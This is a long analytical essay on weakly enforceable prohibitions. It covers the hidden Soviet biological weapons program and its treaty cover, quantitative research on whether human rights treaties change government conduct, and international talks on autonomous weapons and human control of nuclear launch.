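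The Soviet biological weapons program included five military facilities and nearly 50 scientific institutes and production plants working under civilian cover, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Seven or eight of the plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. Soviet scientists turned smallpox, plague, anthrax and the Marburg virus into weapons, and by 1990 they had tested 13 agents along with their delivery systems.

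### How the cover worked

The Soviet Union's cover began when it signed the treaty, joining the governments that had renounced germ warfare. An accuser now had to show that a treaty member was lying, and had little evidence without inspectors.

Dual-use research then hid the weapons work. Biopreparat, which ran the civilian side of the program, appeared to be an ordinary pharmaceutical enterprise but secretly answered to the General Staff. A large civilian industry already used similar methods to make drugs and animal feed. The convention allows work on vaccines and other defenses, and Soviet institutes had long done offensive and defensive research side by side, so a visitor could have seen real vaccine work and learned nothing about the offensive research.

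In the last step, honest parties disband their own programs while the violator keeps building, as in the game in the first section. The Soviet case fits this step less well, because the United States had given up its program more than two years before the treaty existed and would probably have held back without it. But the convention made it harder to return to biological weapons and gave Western governments less reason to prepare for an attack. Zilinskas judges that NATO countries would have been poorly prepared for one on their livestock and crops.

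In April 1979 an accident at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax spores, and the wind carried them over part of the city and to six villages beyond it. At least 66 people died. Soviet authorities covered up the accident by blaming meat from infected animals. They gave the same explanation when the United States asked in 1980, and in 1988 Soviet doctors traveled to America to present it in detail.

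Anthrax does occur in livestock, and people do catch it from meat, so some well-informed Western scientists found the story credible. Among them was the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had urged Nixon to renounce biological weapons. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Meselson led a team that mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, and animals had died farther along the same line. Moscow had meanwhile closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. An inspector with a right of entry might have settled the question in weeks, but it stayed open for thirteen years.

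### What Moscow believed about Washington

Former Soviet weapons scientists described briefings in which the KGB, the Soviet security service, said that the United States was cheating by keeping an offensive program and that the Soviet Union had to match it. Some of the scientists found the briefings a crude appeal to patriotism.

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to claim that the United States was secretly continuing its program. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it had stopped by the middle of that year. It thus overlapped with the months when the Soviet leadership was deciding whether to expand its own program. If the leaders believed the false messages, Soviet behavior fits the assurance game.

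Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that, according to Leitenberg and Zilinskas, Soviet officials appear to have raised production of an anthrax weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. There is less evidence that American disinformation influenced the larger decision. Leitenberg notes that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the disinformation, but they date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the omission proves little. Soviet intelligence also never found a possible site for the supposed American program.

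Senior Soviet intelligence officials would have seen the raw reports showing that the United States really had closed its program, according to Zilinskas, but those reports would not necessarily have reached their subordinates. Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped the armed forces win funding, and Smirnov needed an American threat to save his program. The United States let reporters watch it destroy its stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research center, and complained that the visit was superficial. The belief that the American program continued was probably sincere among many people who worked in the Soviet program and convenient for those who ran it. The convention did nothing to correct that belief, because without inspections a country that complied had no good way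 to prove it.

### Exposure and the failed protocol

People who left the program revealed it. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of one of its laboratories, defected to Britain. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow to close the program as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Politburo documents show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program, yet he repeatedly denied its existence to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher.

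In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, admitted that the Soviet Union had violated the treaty and promised to end the program. That September Russia agreed to give American and British experts access to its military sites. Russian negotiators then spent years on the terms of access, and the talks failed in 1996. American and European aid led to more access than the agreement did. The former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry plants that accepted money to convert to civilian work also let foreigners in, while the military institutes stayed closed. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia went back to saying that the Soviet program had been purely defensive.

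The exposure persuaded many governments that the convention needed verification. From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories, accept visits to them, and allow investigations of suspected breaches. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would expose American defensive research and companies' trade secrets. That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference reviewing the convention broke off without agreement.

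The first objection had some merit. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have granted, and Iraq still did not admit to an offensive program until 1995. But the inspectors did get the admission, partly by tracing imports of bacterial growth medium that far exceeded what Iraq's hospitals needed. The second objection became easier to understand in September 2001, when the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Officials described the work as defensive, which the treaty allows, but an inspector or a rival government would have had trouble telling it from early work on a weapon.

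### What the ban still did

The Biological Weapons Convention has more than 185 parties, but most of them never sought these weapons, so their compliance is largely a selection effect. Germ weapons are slow and unpredictable, they can spread back to the attacker's own troops, and the United States gave them up partly because it doubted their military usefulness. The best-documented programs since 1975, apart from the Soviet one, are those of Iraq and South Africa, which both governments also hid.

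None of the three claimed a right to germ weapons. Ukraine, by contrast, claimed a right to mines when it suspended the Ottawa Convention, and Lithuania implicitly claimed a right to cluster munitions when it withdrew from the treaty banning them. The three states' silence suggests that germ weapons carry a stronger stigma than mines or cluster munitions. It also made the violations harder to find. If the stigma had been weaker, they might have withdrawn openly, which would at least have warned everyone else.

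Secrecy limited what the Soviet Union could do with its biological arsenal. Zilinskas lists as one drawback that a hidden weapon cannot deter an enemy. The program had a higher classification than even the nuclear one, and he thinks only a few people on the General Staff likely knew of it around 1970. No treaty then banned possessing chemical weapons, so Soviet forces could use them in exercises that American officials knew about. The army probably could not have trained the same way with biological weapons if most of its generals had never heard of them.

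Other limits had little to do with secrecy. According to Leitenberg, Soviet biological weapons relied on aircraft that could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, and the stockpile in 1990 still consisted of ordinary strains despite nearly two decades of genetic engineering. Nuclear weapons could also do most of what generals might have wanted biological weapons to do.

Keeping the biological weapons secret would have been an advantage in a nuclear war. Zilinskas infers that planners valued them mainly for use against the survivors of a nuclear exchange, who would have had no vaccines or drugs ready for diseases they did not expect. The plan required only that a few officers know about the weapons and that the enemy believe the treaty was working.

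## Human rights treaties and the evidence on empty promises

The Soviet germ program shows that a government can use a treaty as cover, but a single case can't show how often this happens. Human rights treaties provide a larger sample. Governments that join them promise not to torture, imprison or kill their own people unlawfully. Other states seldom punish a breach, so the wish for esteem is one of the few outside reasons to keep the promise. By 2001 the UN convention against torture had 124 parties and the convention on children's rights had 191, including some of the world's most repressive governments. Since the late 1990s researchers have used statistics to study whether joining changed how these governments behaved.

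### Compliance and effectiveness

A state complies with a treaty if its conduct meets the treaty's standard, while a treaty is effective if it makes a state act differently than it would have without the treaty. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, explains that either can occur without the other.

Suppose the police in some country torture 1,000 detainees a year and would otherwise go on doing so. If the government joins a treaty that bans torture outright and the number falls to 600, the treaty spares 400 people a year even though the country violates it 600 times a year. A state can also comply with a treaty that has not changed its behavior. Under the Kyoto Protocol, states measured their cuts in greenhouse gas emissions against 1990, just before the Soviet economy collapsed, so Russia had made its cuts before it ratified, for reasons unrelated to the climate.

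| | The treaty changed conduct | Conduct would have been the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State complies | Finland destroys a million mines | A state that never wanted germ weapons joins the ban on them |
| State violates | A government tortures less but does not stop | The Soviet Union expands its germ weapons program |

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom warned that high rates of compliance might mean little. States write their own treaties, so they can agree to "shallow" commitments that require little beyond what they already do. Meyer accepts this and adds that low compliance proves just as little. A government may even join a treaty expecting its successors to break it, because the treaty gives the successors' opponents something to hold against them. The legal scholar Eric Posner cited widespread violations as evidence that human rights law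 has failed. OpenGlobalRights' *Twilight or dark glasses?* similarly replies that violations show the law has not ended abuse, but not how much abuse there would have been without it.

### Who joins

Researchers cannot observe the same country inside and outside a treaty at the same time, so they compare members with non-members. The gap between the two groups combines the treaty's effect with any difference that would have existed without it. For example, if 20 of 100 members and 50 of 100 non-members torture routinely, the gap is 30 countries. If 25 of the members would have tortured routinely without the treaty, the treaty accounts for only five of those 30.

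The selection effect usually makes weapons bans look more effective than they are, but it can bias the evidence on human rights treaties in either direction. Democracies join because they need to change little to comply, and abusive governments may join for the praise, which would make a useful treaty look harmful.

Estimates of a treaty's effect can depend heavily on the method used, as a dispute over International Monetary Fund rules shows. Members can accept a legal duty, under Article VIII of the Fund's charter, not to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that governments that had accepted this duty were significantly less likely to impose restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments had differed from the others before they accepted it. When she modeled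 the decision to accept the duty together with the decision to restrict payments, most of the treaty's apparent effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect.

Human rights researchers use several methods to separate a treaty's effect from the effects of the kind of state that joins it. They control for wealth, war and democracy, compare a country with its own past, or match similar countries, as Simmons and Hopkins did. They can also look for an instrument, something that makes ratification more likely but does not otherwise affect how a government treats its people, though good instruments are rare.

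### Worse records after ratification

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, assembled 6,474 country-year records covering 166 countries from 1960 to 1999. She examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of men in parliament. For torture and fair trials, she scored each country herself from the US State Department's annual reports. She then estimated how a country's score varied with the number of years since ratification, controlling for its score the year before, war, population, income, democracy and a time trend.

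Countries that had ratified human rights treaties generally had better scores than countries that had not. Once Hathaway controlled for other factors, however, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practices and several that seemed to be associated with worse ones. Members of the Genocide Convention and the Inter-American torture convention had worse records than she expected. Most of the other worldwide treaties made no significant difference.

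Hathaway explained the result by noting that a treaty both binds a government and lets it announce a position. If outsiders reward the announcement and rarely check its conduct, a government can ratify to relieve pressure for harder reforms. In her reading, State Department reports that mentioned a recent ratification almost always described the country more leniently for that year and a short time afterward. This is fairly direct evidence that ratification shields governments from criticism, though it doesn't show that they used this protection to abuse more people.

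Her results for the main worldwide treaties are fragile. Ratifying the Genocide Convention was significantly associated with worse records only when she controlled for lasting differences between countries, and ratifying the UN torture convention only when she did not. She also had no instrumental variable to separate the effect of ratifying from the reasons countries ratify, and she acknowledged that abusive governments might be more inclined to do so. Full democracies did better in three of the eight tests she ran on them, but those that joined the UN torture convention had worse torture records than she expected.

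Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, tested the idea of cover on 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They scored each state every year from 1, for terror against the whole population, to 5, for a state where torture and political imprisonment are rare. Their model assumes that respect for human rights varies continuously and that fixed thresholds divide it into the five scores. In simplified form, it is

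respect = *a* × last year's score + *b* × treaties ratified + *c* × international organizations + other factors,

where the treaties are the six main UN human rights treaties and the organizations are the international nongovernmental ones to which a state's citizens belong.

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui found that each additional treaty a country ratified was associated with slightly worse conduct (*b* = −0.069), and each additional organization with slightly better conduct (*c* = +0.0003). Both estimates were statistically significant. By these estimates, a country that had ratified all six treaties would need roughly 1,400 organizations to offset them, but the average country had 495. When they tested the treaties separately, all six estimates were negative and five were significant.

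Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's "paradox of empty promises" is that governments ratify human rights treaties for show and may then use ratification to deflect criticism, but activists can cite the same treaties against them. Guatemala had ratified all six core human rights treaties by 1992, and abuses there reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Iraq had ratified five by 1994, the year Amnesty International described its repression as systematic.

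Their statistics don't test every step of this argument. They did not measure whether foreign pressure fell after ratification, as it would have to if ratification shielded governments. Their count of organizations includes all international nongovernmental groups, not only those concerned with human rights. Their model also estimates the influence of these groups separately from that of the treaties, so it can't show that the treaties gave activists their leverage. They also said they could not distinguish governments whose human rights records worsened because they had ratified from those whose records were already worsening.

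### Citizens and courts

Simmons thought researchers should have expected the effects of human rights treaties to vary, rather than looking for an average effect. Her book *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) argued that foreign governments have little interest in enforcing these treaties, so the treaties depend on people at home who stand to gain from them. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) summarizes the theory that people organize if they have a motive and some chance of success. People in a stable democracy already have most of the rights in the treaty, so they have little reason to campaign for it. Those in a stable dictatorship have strong reasons to campaign, but the government can crush them. She therefore expected the largest gains in countries between the two, where the political future is open.

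Beth Simmons tested the effects of human rights treaties on many outcomes, including torture, religious freedom, child labor and girls' schooling, and found improvements mainly in transitional countries, which were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies. She also studied whether activists and courts had used the treaties in campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. Independent courts matter because they let citizens sue at home over commitments their government made in a treaty. Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink later found many more human rights prosecutions in countries that had made specific treaty commitments, and Sikkink and Hunjoon Kim linked such prosecutions to better conduct.

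Selection is hardest to rule out in the countries where Simmons found the gains. A country emerging from dictatorship often ratifies treaties, frees its courts and stops torturing prisoners within a few years, and the fall of the dictator may explain all three. Simmons tried to address this with instrumental variables, including how many neighboring countries had ratified. But when democracy spreads across a region, it can lead countries both to ratify treaties and to treat prisoners better. Her case studies are stronger evidence on this point because they follow particular lawyers and judges using a particular treaty.

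Her theory also suggests why weapons bans work differently. Torture victims usually live under the government that tortures them and can sometimes sue or vote, but the civilians in Kherson whom Russian bomblets kill and injure have no vote in Russia and cannot sue there.

### A moving yardstick

Most of these findings depend on yearly reports by Amnesty International and the State Department. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argued that the reports had become stricter as monitors gained better information, got access to more places and classified more acts as abuse. Amnesty did not document disappearances in Guatemala until 1976, although state agents there had been making opponents disappear since the 1960s. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights said it might in future classify as torture some acts it had previously called inhuman treatment. A government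 that behaved the same in 1980 and 2000 could therefore get a worse score in 2000.

Fariss combined thirteen datasets in a statistical model. Eight came from the monitors' reports. The other five recorded events such as genocides, mass killings and political executions, and their compilers revise old entries when new evidence appears. He compared a version of the model in which the thresholds between scores stay fixed, as earlier researchers had assumed, with one in which the thresholds for the reports can move. The second version fitted the data better, and by its estimates governments' treatment of their people had improved over the decades.

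Fariss then repeated the usual test for the UN torture convention. Members had worse records than non-members with fixed thresholds, but better records with moving ones. The difference between the two estimates was clearly significant, but the positive estimate missed the customary 0.05 cutoff, with a *p*-value just under 0.098. Fariss said that the test was not designed to show cause and that governments with better records may simply be more likely to ratify. He later reported similar positive results for human rights treaties more generally in *The Changing Standard of Accountability and the Positive Relationship between Human Rights* (Fariss 2017).

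The older studies contain hints that he was right. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's negative treaty effects became weaker when they controlled for differences between years, which would absorb a tightening that affected every country equally. Hathaway's measure is also vulnerable to the problem, because years since ratification rise with the calendar, though her time trend should have absorbed some of it. Arnon, Haschke and Park (2023), in *The Right Accounting of Wrongs*, traced the bias to the monitors' reports and not to the academics who turn the reports into scores.

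The weak point in Fariss's method is that the five sets of event data cover mostly large-scale killing. If governments now commit fewer massacres but torture as many prisoners as before, the model could wrongly attribute the lack of progress on torture to stricter reporting. His work removes most of the support for the claim that human rights treaties make abuse worse, but it doesn't establish that they reduce it.

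### Treaties across all fields

In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Hoffman, Baral and colleagues reviewed 224 quantitative studies of treaties of every kind and based their main analysis on the 82 of higher quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, the sea and security, the only design choice that seemed to help was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. In a summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman add that complaint, oversight and transparency procedures made no measurable difference. They conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

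This is the broadest evidence against weakly enforceable prohibitions. The team planned its comparisons by field and by enforcement before seeing the results, in a published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. But several objections limit what we can conclude from this evidence.

- **Enforcement is not random.** States may accept sanctions mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, which would make enforcement look more powerful than it is.
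- **The sources are the disputed ones.** The review found the convention on children's rights to be the most harmful treaty, partly because studies showed worse human rights practices among its members. Studies that rely on the monitors' reports carry Fariss's problem into the review.
- **The common scale hides size.** To compare such different outcomes, the researchers divided each estimated effect by its margin of error. An effect of 2 with a standard error of 1 and an effect of 20 with a standard error of 10 both count as 2.
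- **Few treaties have been studied.** According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the analysis covered 53 treaties. Poirier and Hoffman grant that many of those without measurable effects may have had too little good research.

Trade treaties are an exception because a government that raises tariffs in breach of one can expect its partners to raise theirs, whereas governments don't respond to torture abroad by torturing their own citizens. Weapons bans fall somewhere in between, because a rival can often build the same weapon. Britain used poison gas against Germany five months after the German gas attack at Ypres.

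The review also contains a finding that favors the expressive theory. Studies that measured a treaty's effect from signing found larger effects than studies that measured it from ratification or entry into force. If legal obligation caused the effect, the effect should have grown as the obligation became binding. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing influence governments directly. But governments may sign when they are already changing course, so selection could produce the same pattern.

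### Experiments

Simmons's theory assumes that citizens will hold a government to its treaties. Survey experiments test whether knowing about the law changes what citizens want. Researchers describe a policy to all participants and tell a random half that it would break international law, which lets them avoid the selection problem.

Experiments testing whether information about legal commitments changes public opinion have had mixed results. In 2013 Geoffrey Wallace found that Americans were less willing to support torturing prisoners when they read about legal commitments against it. In a similar 2016 study by Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, a bare majority of the Americans who read no legal argument supported torture, and arguments that it violated international law or the Constitution did not significantly reduce that support. In Turkey, Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree found that reminding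 people of the country's legal duties toward refugees made them less willing to host refugees.

These differences fit Nadler's view that people seldom drop a firm conviction because the law disagrees with it. They also show that citing an international rule can provoke resentment of outsiders. All of these experiments measured opinions a few minutes after people read a short text, which is very different from a government changing its conduct.

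The UN Human Rights Council reviews every member state's record in turn. It set the schedule by lottery, which made it possible to test how review affects governments. One analysis found that review made governments more likely to release political prisoners and to prosecute officials for past abuses, but less likely to set up truth commissions, which investigate a state's conduct and publish the results. Governments under review may be making reforms that outsiders can see while avoiding those that would reveal more about their conduct.

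## Autonomous weapons and human control of nuclear launch

Many governments now promise to keep a human in control of weapons that choose their own targets and of nuclear launch. No treaty contains either promise, and no government can reliably check whether another is keeping it. Researchers studying human rights treaties can at least count prisoners and trials, but there is much less to count here, because these promises concern software and the few seconds an operator has to decide.

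### What counts as autonomous

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Rosert and Sauer trace this definition to a 2012 US military directive. Campaigners for a ban and the ICRC later adopted it, and it became a focal point for diplomats, who had earlier drifted into debating whether a machine could have free will.

By this definition, autonomous weapons are older than modern AI. For decades, some defensive systems without AI have shot at incoming missiles. Israel's Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. Rosert and Sauer count it as fully autonomous because it finds and attacks enemy radars on its own.

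Campaigners want a rule requiring "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Article 36, the British organization that introduced the phrase, said in 2016 that this requires a weapon that behaves predictably, a user who knows enough about the target and its surroundings, time for a person to judge and step in, and someone accountable for the result. Rosert and Sauer call the concept crucial but "still quite fuzzy".

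The difficulty is that human control comes in degrees. An operator who marks a tank on a screen and lets the drone fly the last kilometer by itself has chosen the target. An operator who sends a drone to a patch of forest to hit any tank it recognizes has chosen only a place and a type of target. An operator who approves three targets a minute from a computer's list has formally chosen each one, but may have exercised less judgment than either of the others.

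### Thirteen years of talks

The subject of autonomous weapons reached the United Nations in 2013, when Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on unlawful killings, reported on it to the Human Rights Council. The same year, a coalition of nongovernmental organizations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The CCW held three informal meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts began work in 2017. For years the group could only discuss and report back. By 2025, according to a United Nations transcript, states had asked it to formulate elements of an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", in time for the CCW's 2026 review conference.

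Supporters of a treaty also went to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024, the Assembly called for informal talks in New York the following year (Klare, 2024, *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*). On October 29, 2026, 163 states voted in its First Committee, which handles disarmament, to call on the CCW to advance to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine states abstained (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). This was a reversal for the United States, which had supported the Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023.

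When the review conference opened in Geneva on November 16, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

The conference kept Schialer's two-year period but not the commitment to a protocol. According to Jurist, the expert group will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Because the CCW works by consensus, any of its 128 parties could block a stronger outcome. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement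 but conceded that some would see the glass as half empty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding deal that year.

The backing of a third of the world's states is not enough to start a norm cascade against autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states, more than four-fifths of the UN's membership, voted to begin talks, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half, that support a binding instrument or are open to one. But a vote to begin talks commits a government to almost nothing, and a state can be open to a treaty without being ready to give up a weapon. Three of the five states that voted no also have advanced drone industries, which makes them critical states in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense.

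### American and Russian objections, and a Chinese ban

The United States favored voluntary norms in Geneva. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons and raised procedural objections. Russia is right that those laws forbid attacking civilians whether a person or a machine does the aiming. Most other governments replied that the drafters of those laws never considered machines that decide what to target, and that nobody can say who is to blame when such a machine errs.

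China's position is harder to determine. In December 2016, Lawfare reports, a Chinese paper endorsed a binding protocol modeled on the one against blinding lasers. Another Chinese paper, in April 2018, left out that endorsement. A few days later, China's delegation called for a protocol that would ban only the use of fully autonomous weapons. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest to test swarms of autonomous drones, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), a commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS. A ban on use alone would leave states free to develop and stockpile the weapons, as the Geneva Protocol did with poison gas.

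China also defines the forbidden weapon by five traits. *China's position on autonomous weapons*, a forum post, sets out the 2018 version.

| Trait | Meaning | What escapes the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lethality | It carries enough explosive to kill | Weapons that only disable equipment |
| Autonomy | No human intervenes at any point in the task | Weapons whose operator can step in |
| No termination | Nobody can stop it once it starts | Weapons with an abort command |
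| Indiscriminate effects | It kills and maims whatever the circumstances | Weapons that look for a particular kind of target |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and outgrows what people expected of it | Weapons whose software stays fixed after launch |

According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China would forbid only weapons that have all five traits. The Harpy would stay legal because it seeks out radars and does not learn. The ban would also add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate weapons. It would mostly forbid weapons that armies would refuse anyway, since it is hard to see why any commander would want a lethal machine that nobody could stop or predict.

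A Chinese working paper, *CCW GGE.1 2022 WP.6* (2022), divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate and which would need "appropriate" human involvement. The paper describes its list of unacceptable traits as incomplete, but if a weapon must have every trait on the list to be banned, adding traits makes the ban narrower. The Lieber Institute's analysis concludes that the approach lets Beijing voice humanitarian principles while leaving room for autonomous weapons under human supervision. This gives China mild cover, but it probably earned only modest credit, because Western analysts pointed out the contrast with the swarm contest within days.

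### Directive 3000.09

The American rule on autonomous weapons is an internal Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. It says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human "in the loop", although reporters often say it does. A weapon that picks its own targets needs approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields it. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

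The campaign cannot have caused the directive, because the Pentagon issued it months before the campaign began. The department had its own reasons to want people supervising automated weapons, even without a treaty. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

Inside the American military, the directive has more force than a weakly enforceable prohibition, since an official who ignores it can lose their career. For other governments, it is only a statement of current policy. The defense secretary can rewrite it, as successive presidents rewrote the policy on landmines. In 2026, the Pentagon refused to promise Anthropic that it would not use the AI company's models in autonomous weapons.

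Most governments use similar language. French president Emmanuel Macron told an interviewer in 2018 that he was "dead against" weapons that decide for themselves, and German coalition agreements have called for a ban since 2013. Rosert and Sauer describe this broad agreement on meaningful human control as lip service. Still, hardly any government has publicly defended letting a machine decide whom to kill, so the norm has some influence on what governments are willing to say.

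### What armies have used

The best-known early case comes from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with the Tripoli government had hunted down retreating fighters in 2020 with weapons that included the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone. The panel said that these weapons could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed anyone by itself. The manufacturer, STM, denied that the drone could attack a person unless an operator pressed the button. Finnemore and Sikkink expect norms to leave evidence such as this denial.

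In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure toward autonomy. A remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link usually misses, so both armies have fitted drones with software that tracks a target the pilot has marked and finishes the attack on its own. Some drones may also choose their own targets. *New Scientist* reported in 2023 that Ukrainian Saker drones had found and attacked vehicles without human help, and in 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select its own targets. Activists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that armed forces had used such weapons in a few conflicts but not widely.

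In April 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that, during the war in Gaza, an Israeli military program called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the program was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts made their own assessments. If the report is right, a person approved every strike, but describing this as having a "human in the loop" made a cursory check sound like control. A rule that requires only a person's approval makes it easier to present such checks as human control.

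None of this shows that the norm has kept weapons off the battlefield. Recognition software makes mistakes, and a commander whose own troops are nearby has good reason to prefer a pilot, so armies would probably have held back about as much without any campaign. When jamming made autonomy useful, the armies in Ukraine adopted as much of it as worked. Each was unlikely to do otherwise while its enemy was doing the same. The norm has more visibly affected how manufacturers and ministries describe their weapons.

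Stigma is hard to attach to anyone who breaks a norm against autonomous weapons. A drone that chose its own target can look identical to one that a pilot steered, and may leave the same wreckage and wounds. Often only the software differs, and an army could change it overnight. An army that breaks the norm can therefore expect to escape detection most of the time, so stigma does little to restrain it.

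### A strategy from other weapons

Rosert and Sauer argued in 2020 that the campaign against autonomous weapons was copying the campaigns against mines and blinding lasers, although the issue differs from both. It made the same argument, that the weapon strikes civilians and soldiers alike, and sought the same kind of rule, a treaty banning a type of weapon. It was also following the mine campaign's route from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) toward talks elsewhere.

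Their main objection is that autonomy is a function rather than a type of weapon, and an army can add it to almost any weapon and turn it up or down during a mission. Mines and blinding lasers are easy to recognize, and each causes a typical injury that campaigners could show to the public, whereas autonomous weapons have no typical shape or injury. The phrase "killer robots" gets attention, but it makes the subject sound like science fiction, which helps governments that call the talks premature.

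The campaigners' argument that machines could not tell a soldier from a civilian may also weaken over time. If software improves until it does this as well as a tired human pilot, an army can argue that its autonomous weapon is the more lawful choice. Rosert and Sauer therefore wanted the campaign to rest its case on human dignity, the idea that letting a machine make a life-and-death decision treats the person as an object, however accurate the machine is. They proposed a positive duty to keep meaningful human control over any weapon instead of a ban. They also wanted CCW members to drop consensus and vote, which the convention allows, rather than leave the CCW.

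Some of this has happened. The campaign had begun to support a positive duty by 2019, and the ICRC now asks for binding rules that preserve meaningful human control. Political conditions have also improved since 2020, when only 30 CCW members backed a ban and no government had taken the lead as Canada did on mines. Rosert and Sauer thought then that it was too early to leave the CCW, a view that is harder to defend now that seven governments are leading and 98 are at least open to a treaty.

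The appeal to dignity isn't specific to AI, since a landmine also kills without anyone choosing the victim, and governments that still lay mines are unlikely to find it decisive. Majority voting wouldn't bind the holdouts, because each CCW member chooses which protocols to accept. The United States and Russia could lose the vote and stay out, which would leave the new protocol about where the mine treaty is. A duty of control is also harder to monitor than a ban, because researchers can photograph a mine's factory markings but can't observe how carefully an operator thought.

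Rosert and Sauer also compare campaign strategies but say little about the weapons' military value. The two successful campaigns they study targeted a weapon of doubtful value and one that almost no army missed. Autonomy promises faster reactions and drones that jamming can't stop. In the game, this gives a lone builder a high payoff, which better campaign messaging does not reduce.

### Pledges about nuclear launch

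According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, governments since 2023 have paid more attention to AI in all military uses, not only in weapons that choose their own targets. AI would be most dangerous in a country's nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, computers and radio links that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to the forces.

The three Western nuclear powers made their pledges first. In 2022 the United States said in its Nuclear Posture Review that a human would stay in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain promised the same year that its nuclear weapons would always remain under human political control. Both countries and France then included a common version of the pledge in a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation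 Treaty. In 2024 an American official publicly urged Russia and China to make the same commitment.

China did so that November, when Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House said they had agreed that neither country would hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) also reports that the agreement did not arise from concern that either country was about to hand over that control.

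A year later, on December 1, 2025, the General Assembly adopted a resolution demanding that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, including China's. According to the United Nations, the nine opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea and Israel. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, note that every nuclear weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

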